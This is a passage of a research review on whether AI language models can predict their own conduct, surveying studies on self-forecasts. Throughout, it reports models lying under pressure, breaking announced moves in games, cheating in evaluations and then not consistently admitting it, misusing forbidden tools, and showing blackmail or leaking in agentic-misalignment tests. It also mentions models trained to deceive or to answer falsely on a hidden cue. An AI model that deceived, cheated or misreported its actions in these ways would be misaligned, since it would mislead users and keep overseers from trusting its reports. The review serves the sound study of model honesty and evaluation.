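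For this comparison the researchers kept only scenarios on which fewer than 70 percent of human participants agreed. This restriction is sound, because even a cautious model may recommend acting fast when one answer is clearly right. But it also limits the conclusion, since a model that calls itself cautious might be right about how it behaves in most situations and wrong about the contested ones. As with Andric's percentages, the failure of self-ratings to rank the models correctly is stronger evidence than the gap between a model's self-rating and how often it chooses cautiously.

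These results may all be weak because the questions are too broad. Personality ratings predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, whereas correlations for intentions to do a particular thing reach about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about specific behavior, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a card game they were about to play. The answer is closer to a self-forecast than a trait rating is, but it doesn't specify how many cards the model will flip. The study varied each model's settings and instructions and measured whether its behavior changed along with its answers.

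| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging its confidence in its own answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to someone else's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risky card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The first row uses the model's attitude to the behavior, and the other rows use its stated intention. Across these tasks, the correlation averaged about 0.40 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, which is in the range found for people. Personality ratings predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. So specific questions help, but mostly while the model can still see its answers. When the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a reliably positive correlation overall.

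The second row shows why. The models gave similar self-reports in both arrangements, but there was almost no correlation (−0.02) between how much they gave in with the questionnaire in view and how much they gave in without it. Answering the questions had changed what the models did next. In a study that collects a forecast and then observes the choice in the same conversation, this effect would look like self-knowledge.

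In a fourth task, on implicit bias, a model that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to give more stereotyped answers. The relationship was stable, with a correlation of −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones. The model's statements could therefore still help predict its answers, but only for someone who knew the relationship was reversed.

### Where stated preferences do predict choices

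A model's statements can predict its choices in a separate conversation almost perfectly when the two questions are similar enough. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five unnamed frontier models every pair from a list of 72 entities and asked which they preferred. In separate queries, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The rank correlation between preference and advice was between 0.94 and 0.98 in every model. When the models instead divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlation between preference and allocation was between 0.80 and 0.91.

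These are the strongest correlations in this area, and they come from separate conversations, so the models weren't repeating an answer they could see. But the two questions are nearly the same, since saying you prefer one charity to another almost tells people which one you would recommend. To reduce refusals, the researchers also said in the prompt that they understood the decision was subjective, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged the models to follow their own preferences. The models were advising on someone else's money, so the results show where they would direct a gift but not how much they would give.

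The link was weaker when the later task was less like choosing a recipient. When Slama and colleagues stopped using techniques that discouraged refusals, all five models refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. The researchers then told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to an entity they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no reliable difference. On longer tasks that the models carried out as agents, preferences had no detectable effect.

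A model's actual choices can also vary with the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares how three recent open models treated a partner in one-shot allocations, which resemble dictator games, and in games where the outcome also depended on the partner's choices. All three weighed the partner's earnings about as heavily as their own in the allocations, but gave them almost no weight in the games. A model that correctly predicted its even split in a dictator game would therefore overestimate its generosity if it assumed it would be as considerate in these other games.

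## Do models foresee their own lying and cheating?

A model's forecast of its own lying is harder to interpret than its forecast of giving, because the forecast may itself be a lie. If a model predicts that it will report a die roll truthfully and then inflates the number, the prediction may have been a sincere mistake or a lie. Lying is also harder to score than giving, because a false statement is a lie only if the model treats it as false.

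Models can forecast their own honesty before they act, promise it to other players, or report on it afterwards. Most of the evidence concerns promises and confessions rather than forecasts.

### Picking the typical answer

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used a multiple-choice test that comes close to a self-forecast. They showed a model a scenario and two answers it had written earlier, without saying who wrote them. A second model, acting as a monitor, had flagged one answer as deceptive and cleared the other. They told the first model to pick the answer it would most likely produce, based on its typical behavior and without explicitly evaluating ethics.

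The scenarios came from three collections. ThoughtCrime offers ethically charged choices between two options, and DeceptionBench puts the model under conflicting incentives. MASK, introduced in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), pressures models to contradict what they believe. The table shows how often each model picked the deceptive answer as its own, and how often the monitor flagged the model's answers when nobody had ordered it to deceive.

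| Scenarios | Qwen3-32B: picked deceptive answer | Qwen3-32B: deceived unprompted | GPT-OSS-20B: picked deceptive answer | GPT-OSS-20B: deceived unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime | 9% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| DeceptionBench | 31% | 47% | under 1% | 11% |
| MASK | 28% | 27% | 2% | 8% |

Both models mostly did not pick the deceptive answers as their own. On DeceptionBench, Qwen3-32B deceived in 47 percent of scenarios but picked the deceptive answer in only 31 percent of pairs. These percentages describe different situations, so the gap between them doesn't establish an idealizing bias. The deceptive answers in the pairs came from prompts that ordered the model to say something false, and the self-prediction question left that order out. A model that lies only when ordered to would be correct not to pick them. On ThoughtCrime, neither model deceived without an order, so not picking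 the deceptive answers was the correct forecast.

The percentages also cover different scenarios. Asad and colleagues used a pair only if the monitor had cleared the answer that the model gave without the order. The model's original answer was therefore honest in every pair, and picking the deceptive answer counted as an error. By this standard, Qwen3-32B's errors on DeceptionBench understated its honesty. A single honest answer is weak evidence, though, because a model that deceives in nearly half of all scenarios might well deceive on a second try. The test also leaves out the scenarios in which the model had deceived without the order, so it can't show whether the model would recognize that behavior as typical.

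A model could also have done well on this test without forecasting its own behavior. If it always chose the answer it considered more proper, it would have matched its recorded conduct every time. Telling it not to evaluate ethics explicitly doesn't prevent this. GPT-OSS-20B's picks are consistent with either forecasting or choosing the more proper answer. Qwen3-32B's are harder to explain by a preference for proper answers alone, because in MASK's disinformation scenarios it picked the deceptive answer 56 percent of the time, which is about chance. The pairs also included the reasoning behind each answer, so a model might have chosen between them by noticing reasoning about an order that was missing from the question.

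Researchers would get better evidence by pairing an honest answer with a deceptive one that the model wrote without being told to deceive. They could also put the instruction to deceive back into the question, which would make the false answer the correct forecast for a model that obeys. Separately, they could ask the model which answer is more proper. If it chose the same answers as in its forecasts, even where it had acted dishonestly, those forecasts would just be moral judgments.

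Asad and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 scenarios answered with the unethical option. The retrained model picked the deceptive answer in 48 percent of ThoughtCrime pairs and 74 percent of DeceptionBench pairs. Its behavior on DeceptionBench seems to have changed much less. Among the answers that the researchers later re-scored, the monitor had flagged 44 percent of the retrained model's and 47 percent of the original's. Training may have changed which answer the model picks when asked about itself without making it deceive more often. But the monitor does not flag openly unethical answers, so the model may have behaved worse in ways this count does not capture.

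Preferences that models state beforehand give some indication of which models lie. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less on MASK. The correlation was −0.52 when the researchers counted cases in which a model had no consistent belief, and stronger when they left those cases out. The preferences help rank models, but they are not self-forecasts and don't show how often any one model will lie.

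### Announcements in one-shot games

Other players act on a promise, so a model can gain by promising one thing and doing another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games that each lasted one round, with groups of three to five players. Three of the games offer two options:

- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody accepts a small cost.
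- In the Diner's Dilemma, players split the bill equally and can order a cheap or an expensive dish.
- In the El Farol Bar game, going out is fun only if fewer than half of the players go.

In the other three, each player picks a number from 0 to 5: how many fish to take from a shared lake (Tragedy of the Commons), how many tokens to put into a common pool (Public Goods), or how much effort to put into a project whose reward depends on the laziest member (Weakest Link).

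The prompt told each model to maximize its own payout. The model read that it had publicly announced a certain move, saw what the others had announced, and then chose in private. The researchers had written the announcements themselves so that every model would face the same situations. The study therefore shows how far an announcement attributed to a model constrains its choice, but it doesn't test promises or forecasts that the model made itself.

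On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6 percent of cases, from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues call every such departure a lie and sort the lies by the effects they would have if the other players did as they announced.

| Type | Effect on the model's payoff | Effect on the group | How often models did it when they could |
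|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | better | no worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | better | worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | no better | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | no better | no better | 19.3% |

Suppose three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. The model has announced that it will catch 2 fish, and the others have announced 4 each, for a total of 10. If the model catches only 1, the lake survives and everybody gains, so the departure from its announcement is win-win. Catching none also saves the lake but earns the model nothing, so that departure is altruistic. Few people would object to the model breaking its word in either case.

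The 56.6 percent is also less alarming than it sounds. Imagine a player who pays no attention to its own announcement. The study paired every possible announcement with every situation, so this player would depart from it half the time in games with two options and five-sixths of the time in games with six. Averaged over the six games, that is

(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 5/6) / 6 = 2/3

GPT-5-mini departed from its assigned announcement in 66.7 percent of cases, and its rates in the individual games also matched this calculation. Most of the other models departed less than two-thirds of the time, so they stuck to their announcements somewhat more often than a player who ignored them would.

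Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the explanations for 20,428 departures. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement, with the share ranging from 19 percent for Qwen3-235B to 83 percent for GPT-5-mini. Only about 16 percent got one of the top two ratings, for explicitly treating the move as deception or for reasoning strategically about announcements. The researchers conclude that most departures come from maximizing payoffs without reflection. That may be right, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have considered the announcement and left it out of a one-sentence explanation.

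### Bad forecast, change of plan or lie

Suppose a model writes its own announcement that it will contribute 5 tokens, then contributes 1. It may have wrongly predicted its own choice. It may have planned to contribute 5 until it saw that nobody else would contribute much. Or it may have planned to contribute 1 all along and said 5 to encourage the others to contribute.

To check whether the announcement was a lie, the experimenter could describe the game to the model in a separate, private conversation, give it the information it had when it made the announcement, and ask what it would contribute. A private forecast of 1 would point to a lie. A forecast of 5 would suggest that the announcement was sincere, although the model could lie there too. To find out whether a sincere model changed its plan, the experimenter could hide the other players' announcements until after the move. If the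 model then contributed 5, the announcements had probably changed its mind. If it still contributed 1, its forecast was wrong.

Varying whether the announcement can influence anyone also helps distinguish lies from bad forecasts. When the announcement can't influence anyone, lies told for gain should become rarer, but bad forecasts should be just as common.

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) reports a version of this test in which eight older models each picked option A or B, then wrote a free-form message to the other player. Because the choice was already made, a false message about it can't be a failed forecast or a change of plan. In a game where one player's gain was the other's loss, Llama 3 70B misstated its choice in 71 of 144 rounds, Claude 3 Opus in 32, GPT-4 Turbo in 23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none.

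When the other player had already chosen, so that the message could no longer affect the result, the number of false messages fell to 25 for Llama 3 70B, 5 for Claude 3 Opus and none for GPT-4 Turbo. Carelessness alone doesn't explain why the models sent fewer false messages when lying was useless. The prompts told the models to earn as many points for themselves as possible, so the results don't show how often they would lie without that goal.

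### Owning up afterwards

Asking a model what it has already done shows whether it classifies its own conduct as the experimenter does. The MASK benchmark is useful here because it separates lies from mistakes. Ren and colleagues first pressure a model to say something false, for instance in a press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times without that pressure to establish what it believes, and count the pressured answer as a lie only if it contradicts this belief. Among the early-2025 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Grok 2 in 63 percent. Researchers have also asked models to forecast their own lying rates on MASK.

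After GPT-4o answered, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied, using a question meant to remove the pressure to lie, for example by taking the model out of its assigned role. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. That figure includes honest answers that it correctly called honest, so it isn't the share of lies that it admitted. But the published rates imply that about half or more of these cases were lies, so even if every disagreement was a lie that GPT-4o denied, it admitted at least roughly two-thirds of its lies.

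Admission rates can be even higher when the question is easier. Asad and colleagues showed models their own flagged answers, said that the model had written them, and supplied a definition of deception. Qwen3-32B called 92 percent of the flagged answers deceptive, compared with 7 percent of the cleared ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 97 and 1 percent. The retrained Qwen3-32B recognized at least 95 percent of its flagged answers as deceptive, including many that it had picked as typical of itself, so recognizing deception didn't stop it from predicting that it would deceive. The models also often said that the deception would have been apparent when they wrote the answer, but they had no memory of writing it and could only infer this from the text.

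The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found self-reports much less dependable when models broke the rules of a task. According to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

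If a model doesn't regard an action as cheating, it can sincerely predict that it won't cheat and then take that action. A question such as "Would you cheat?" therefore tests the model's definition of cheating as well as its foresight. Asking whether it would take a particular action avoids much of this problem.

Asking a model about its answer can also reveal more than asking it about itself. Asad and colleagues had models rate how likely each answer was to be correct as they gave it. On DeceptionBench, when not told to deceive, Qwen3-32B gave an average rating of 0.81 to answers cleared of deception and 0.35 to answers flagged as deceptive. In a random pair with one of each, the flagged answer has the lower rating about 88 percent of the time.

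The method fails when training has changed what the model treats as true. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name, appeared. When the cue was present, two of these models gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87.

### Forecasting a die-roll report

The die-roll task avoids the problem of definitions because a lie is a reported number that differs from the roll. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, and higher reports earned more money. When the instructions asked for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time. When people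 asked for honesty, the agents overwhelmingly reported honestly.

The models' honesty in this task thus depended mostly on what the user asked for, but small additions to the prompt also mattered. Of six added warnings, only an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's message, made refusing to cheat the most common response in all four models. A self-forecast would have to be based on the full instructions, because a prediction such as "I would report the roll honestly" may hold for one client but not another.

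Köbis and colleagues compared machine agents with human ones. They did not compare a model's forecasts of its own die-roll reports with the reports themselves, and it is unclear whether anyone has. A simple experiment could do this. In one conversation, the experimenter gives the model a client's instructions, says that the die shows a 2, and asks what number it would report. In another, the model receives the same instructions and the same roll, and has to report. If it forecasts honest reports for all six faces but always reports a 6, its average forecast is 3.5 and its signed bias is −2.5, meaning that it forecasts more honesty than it shows. Asking in a third conversation what an agent ought to report would show whether the forecast only restated the rule.

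## Does a self-forecast describe this model or AI assistants in general?

In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiment, agents overwhelmingly reported honestly when people asked them to. A model that forecasts its own honesty in this task will therefore usually be right, but it doesn't need to know anything about itself to make this forecast. It may have learned from its training text that AI assistants tend to follow such instructions.

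To separate a model's self-knowledge from its general knowledge of AI assistants, researchers need forecasts made without asking the model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar collected several kinds of these forecasts between June and August 2026. They found that a model's forecasts about itself mostly fit other models equally well, and that asking about "you" mainly makes the answer more flattering.

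### Nine behaviors and fifteen kinds of forecast

The study covers nine evaluations based on public benchmarks. Each one divides a behavior into situations and measures how often every model shows the behavior in each situation.

| Evaluation | What the model might do | Situations in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drop a correct exam answer when the user disagrees | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Pick an exam answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
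| Capability | Answer exam questions correctly | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Treat applicants for loans, jobs or parole differently by demographic group | 33 |
| MASK | Say something it does not believe, under pressure | 9 |
| PropensityBench | Misuse a forbidden tool under growing pressure | 10 |
| τ²-bench, policy | Break an airline's rules for an insistent customer | 7 |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Hand that customer over to a human | 7 |
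| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die when its goals are under threat | 24 |

The pool has twelve entries from nine models. Six smaller models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4 nano, appear once. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning off and once with it set to low, because reasoning can change both a model's forecast and its choices.

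Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of forecasting these rates. Some rely on the model's own answers, some on another model's, and one only on measurements. They chose the best settings for each method on a practice set of situations and kept them fixed. Before scoring the remaining situations, they wrote down 13 predictions. Nine were correct, one was partly correct, and three were wrong. They ran the final test only once, so they couldn't adjust the wording until they got the result they wanted.

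### From question to score

One example is Llama-3.3-70B's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. The model gets 20 multiple-choice questions from one academic subject, such as law, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. If the model first answers 15 questions correctly and then abandons 6 of those answers, its sycophancy rate for law is 6/15, or 40 percent. Repeating this for every subject gives a list of rates to forecast.

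For the forecast, the model reads a description of the exchange, including the subject, and says in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. This is a self-forecast, though Blandfort and Pawar call it a self-report. Llama answered zero for every subject, which counts as a correlation of zero.

Llama forecasts its behavior better when it sees the exam questions themselves. It reads one question at a time, together with the user's objection, and predicts what it would do. The average over the 20 questions is its forecast for the subject. These forecasts correlated with Llama's actual behavior at 0.20, while the other models' measured rates, averaged for each subject, correlated with it at 0.37. The other models' behavior was therefore a better guide to which subjects Llama would give in on than Llama's own forecasts were.

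### Taking the self out of the question

The pattern was similar across the study. The table shows average correlations between forecast and conduct, with separate columns for lying (MASK) and misuse (PropensityBench). The averages for the two forecasts based on past records exclude agentic misalignment because it had no practice set to supply those records.

| What the forecaster sees | Who forecasts, and about whom | All evaluations | Lying | Misuse |
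|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description | The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| A description | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| The model's past record | The model, about itself | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The model's past record | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
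| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody: the average is the forecast | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The correlation of 0.04 may be so low because a bare description doesn't contain enough information for anyone to make an accurate forecast. Blandfort and Pawar also had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and observed how the tested models behaved in them. That behavior correlated with behavior in the original evaluations at only 0.14. A model that knew exactly how it would act in the kind of situation described might therefore still score badly. Forecasts made when the model can see the exact test items are a fairer test.

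With those items, the self-forecast reached 0.24 and the generic-agent forecast 0.28. If self-forecasts drew on information specific to the model, the self-forecast should have scored higher. The 95 percent confidence interval for the self-forecast's advantage runs from −0.10 to +0.03, so the two may be equally accurate, and any benefit from asking about "you" is probably small.

A model may imagine its own response even when asked to forecast a generic agent's, especially if the surrounding text addresses the model as "you". To check this, Blandfort and Pawar tested the six smaller models on the practice set with instructions rewritten so that "you" did not appear before the final question. The correlations were 0.37 for the self-forecast and 0.38 for the generic-agent forecast, so removing "you" did not reveal an advantage for the self-forecast.

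Another test used the difference between a model's forecast for itself and its forecast for AI agents in general. If a model says it would give in more often in law than AI agents in general would, and this reflects self-knowledge, it should actually give in more often in law than other models do. The correlations between the forecast and actual differences ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 across the four versions of the test, and none was distinguishable from zero.

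### Borrowing another model's answers

Other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's conduct better than its own forecasts did (0.35 compared with 0.24). This is a somewhat unfair comparison because it sets the average of ten or eleven forecasters against a single one. Averaging cancels out individual errors, so the group's average can be more accurate even if each forecaster in it is less accurate than the model itself.

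Comparing forecasters one at a time avoids this problem. Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's self-forecasts against its own conduct and against every other model's. Leaving out forecasts that never varied, the average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own conduct and 0.25 with another model's, a self-advantage of 0.02.

The self-advantage for misuse was 0.21 on the practice set but −0.11 on the final test, and for exam accuracy it dropped from 0.17 to 0.03. A study without a final test might have reported the practice-set results as self-knowledge.

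To test whether a model understands its own record better than an outsider does, the researchers showed models their measured rates in some situations and asked them to forecast the rest. They gave an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, the same records and the name of the model. The analyst's forecasts correlated with the models' conduct at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models' own forecasts, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

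Sonnet 4 may just be better at spotting patterns, so all six smaller models also read one another's records. They did about as well with their own record (0.24) as with another model's (0.25), so the useful information was evidently in the record and available to any reader. Training on such records may not change this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. After training on one model's data, the two models predicted that model's behavior equally well.

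The last row of the table, the cross-model mean, is the average of the other models' measured behavior. Its correlation of 0.53 is far higher than any self-forecast's, but this alone doesn't show that models lack self-knowledge, since the mean is calculated from real test results that the models never saw. It is more useful for working out how much of a model's behavior is specific to that model.

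### How much is there to know?

If all models find the same subjects hard, a forecast based on perfect self-knowledge would be no more accurate than one based on how models perform in general. A test that finds no self-knowledge is therefore informative only where models differ by more than measurement noise.

Each measured rate is noisy because it comes from a limited number of trials. A model that gives in 40 percent of the time in the long run may give in only 30 percent on a particular set of questions, so even a perfect forecaster would miss the measured rate. Blandfort and Pawar simulated measuring every rate twice and calculated the correlation between the two sets of results. The square root of this correlation is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. If the two sets correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8.

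They then estimated how much of the reliable variation is specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's conduct and the cross-model mean, and c is the noise ceiling. The square converts a correlation into a share of the variation explained. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is

1 − (0.6/0.8)² = 1 − 0.5625 ≈ 0.44

so other models' behavior accounts for 56 percent of what could be predicted, and the remaining 44 percent is specific to this model. Without the ceiling, the calculation would be 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which wrongly counts noise as something the model could have known about itself.

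The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for reward hacking. It was 0.62 for misuse, 0.69 for handing customers over to a human, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. DiscrimEval is therefore a much better place to look for self-knowledge than the exam. When the exact items were shown, self-forecasts on DiscrimEval reached 0.26, and so did generic-agent forecasts.

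The two airline evaluations are less clear. The self-forecast had a higher correlation than the generic-agent forecast, both for breaking rules (0.11 versus −0.09) and for handing over the customer (0.22 versus 0.02). Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, and a model has a lot to know about itself in these evaluations. But other models' forecasts about themselves did better for breaking rules (0.24) and about as well for handing over the customer (0.21). Each evaluation also has only seven situations in the final test, so a single model's correlation has to exceed about 0.75 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

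The share is also only an upper limit, because a model may have stable habits it cannot report. It also depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a close relative of Llama would raise the correlation between Llama's conduct and the cross-model mean, and so shrink Llama's share, without changing what Llama can report about itself.

The researchers excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model entry and evaluation. In nine, the behavior never occurred, so there was no pattern to predict, and in the other six the measurements were too noisy.

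### Lying and misuse

Lying and misuse are the closest of the nine evaluations to the honesty tasks in the previous section. From a description of the misuse scenarios, every model forecast that it would never use the forbidden tool, whatever the situation. Since all these forecasts were zero, their signed bias of −0.42 means that the models used the tool about 42 percent of the time on average. (This leaves out GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, which never did.)

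Showing the models how each task began hardly improved their forecasts of their own tool misuse. Those forecasts still had a correlation of only 0.06 with the models' actual misuse, while their forecasts for a generic AI agent reached 0.43. The models therefore had useful information about which situations lead AI agents to misuse tools, but their forecasts about themselves barely reflected it.

For lying, the models saw everything that would be in the prompt, and their self-forecasts reached 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the generic-agent forecast. The cross-model mean reached 0.73, so the situations that make one model lie usually make the others lie too. The outside analyst also did so well because most models share this pattern, which can be seen from a few measured rates.

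Models did better when asked indirectly. The correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.35 when they had to say in which of two described situations they would be more likely to lie. This question may be easier to answer candidly because a model doesn't have to state how often it would lie. Some of the apparent ignorance is therefore a failure to report what the model knows. But a model could also give these better answers from general knowledge of when AI assistants lie, without knowing anything specific to itself.

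These results rest on only nine situations for lying and ten for misuse. All the models faced the same situations, so testing many models doesn't make up for the small number of them.

### The self appears as a bias

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their forecasts became more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, self-forecasts were lower than generic-agent forecasts by 15 percentage points when models worked from a description (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 19) and by 9 points when they saw the exact items (7 to 12). The models forecast higher exam accuracy for themselves than for AI agents in general, so they weren't just giving lower numbers for themselves. On DiscrimEval, where neither direction is more flattering, asking about the self made almost no difference.

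Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they planned. The signed bias for each evaluation, in percentage points, also shows that more flattering forecasts are not always less accurate.

| Evaluation | Self, from a description | AI agents, from a description | Self, with exact items | AI agents, with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
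| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −9 | −1 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −21 | −16 |
| Breaking airline rules | −12 | −5 | −1 | +6 |
| Misuse | −42 | −35 | −29 | −19 |
| Lying | −34 | −19 | +15 | +28 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −33 | −18 |

For reward hacking, models' forecasts of their own behavior from a description were almost unbiased, while their forecasts for a generic AI agent were 31 points too high. Without this evaluation, the average gap between the two forecasts falls from 15 points to about 11. When shown the exact items, models overestimated how often they would lie by 15 points, though they still described themselves as more honest than AI agents in general.

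Averaged over all nine evaluations, the generic question had a bias of −2 points with the items in view, compared with −9 for the self-forecast. Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend it as the best-calibrated way of asking. But its mean absolute error was 24 points, slightly more than the self-forecast's 23. Its bias is small because its overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out, so it is a better guide to how often models misbehave overall than to how often a particular model will misbehave in a given situation.

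### How this differs from people

People's self-forecasts are biased too, but they still help predict who will act, as in the voting study. Asking a model about itself adds this bias but does little to help predict which models will act.

Blandfort and Pawar measured how well models' self-forecasts matched their conduct after accounting for the average behavior of other models. Forecasts made from a description added nothing detectable (a correlation of 0.04, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.14). Forecasts made with the exact items in view did add something (a correlation of 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20), mainly on DiscrimEval and sycophancy. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, but a model could get the same result by reading the items well and noticing something that other models' average behavior doesn't reflect.

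The human and model correlations measure slightly different things. The voting study tested predictions of which people would vote, while the model study tested predictions of the situations in which a given model would misbehave. A student can correctly say that she will vote without knowing what might stop her. People also don't always predict their own outcomes better than others do. Dunning cites research in which supervisors and peers predicted surgical residents' final exam results better than the residents' own ratings did.

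Trait self-reports aren't forecasts, but they allow a comparison between models that is closer to the human one. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had models rate themselves on typical AI behaviors, such as refusing too readily, and asked 151 people to rate samples of the models' writing. The self-ratings and the human ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09, though verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. For responsiveness, the self-ratings correlated much more strongly with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18), as would be expected if the models' ratings reflect a shared picture of AI assistants that differs somewhat from what people see.

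Self-reports can also differ from one another without becoming more accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models personas, which made their self-reports more distinct and more stable between conversations. The personas did not restore the match between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations.

### Larger models and more reasoning

On four evaluations suited to the comparison, the correlation between self-forecasts from a description and actual conduct was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for the smaller models. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so there may still be an improvement that the comparison failed to detect. Blandfort and Pawar had expected to be able to rule out an improvement of 0.05 or more, but they couldn't. Across the twelve entries, those with better exam results also tended to forecast themselves better (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few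 entries this could easily be chance.

When they could see the exact items, the frontier models reached 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. The frontier models did equally well when asked about AI agents in general, and their self-forecasts matched the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own.

Reasoning had a similar effect. It raised the correlation of self-forecasts made with the exact items by 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.06 for GPT-5.5, and lowered it by 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 5. The correlations of the generic-agent forecasts changed by 0.28, 0.26 and −0.05, respectively. Reasoning seems to have helped DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 work out how an AI assistant would respond to an item, without improving their knowledge of themselves. The study used only low-effort reasoning, so longer reasoning might have a different effect.

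### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Other studies do find that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, including on moral questions. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. Without reasoning step by step, each model predicted the probabilities it would assign to the options after reasoning. This is a true self-forecast, although it forecasts stated probabilities rather than an action. Across this and three other tasks, such as predicting a word in their own reply, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

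Differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Naphade and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which three models disagreed, which left more model-specific behavior to predict. They also tested predictions about single prompts. A model that reads a dilemma can come to favor one option and report it as its forecast, whereas another model reading the same dilemma will favor a different one.

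Reading a question seems to give a model some information about how it will answer. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this on their practice set. When a model forecast a different, named model's results on exam questions, its forecasts matched its own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). This could count as privileged access, but it wouldn't help with a general question, such as how often the model lies, because such a question gives the model no particular case to react to.

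GPT-5.2's forecasts can't come only from a quick inclination, because they were closer to the answers it gave after reasoning than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas were. The model may have predicted how reasoning would change its answers. Or a prompt about careful reasoning may have led it to give more moderate probabilities, which could score better because the measure that Naphade and colleagues used penalizes confident errors heavily.

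A model's explanation of an answer it has already given can also contain information specific to that model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to answer questions, including some moral dilemmas, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a similar question. Reading the explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the predictors' avoidable errors. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger.

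A model may therefore be able to give some information about the criteria behind an answer it has just given, even if it can't forecast its behavior from a description. These explanations are not always reliable. When GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving into four women, it stayed on course and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

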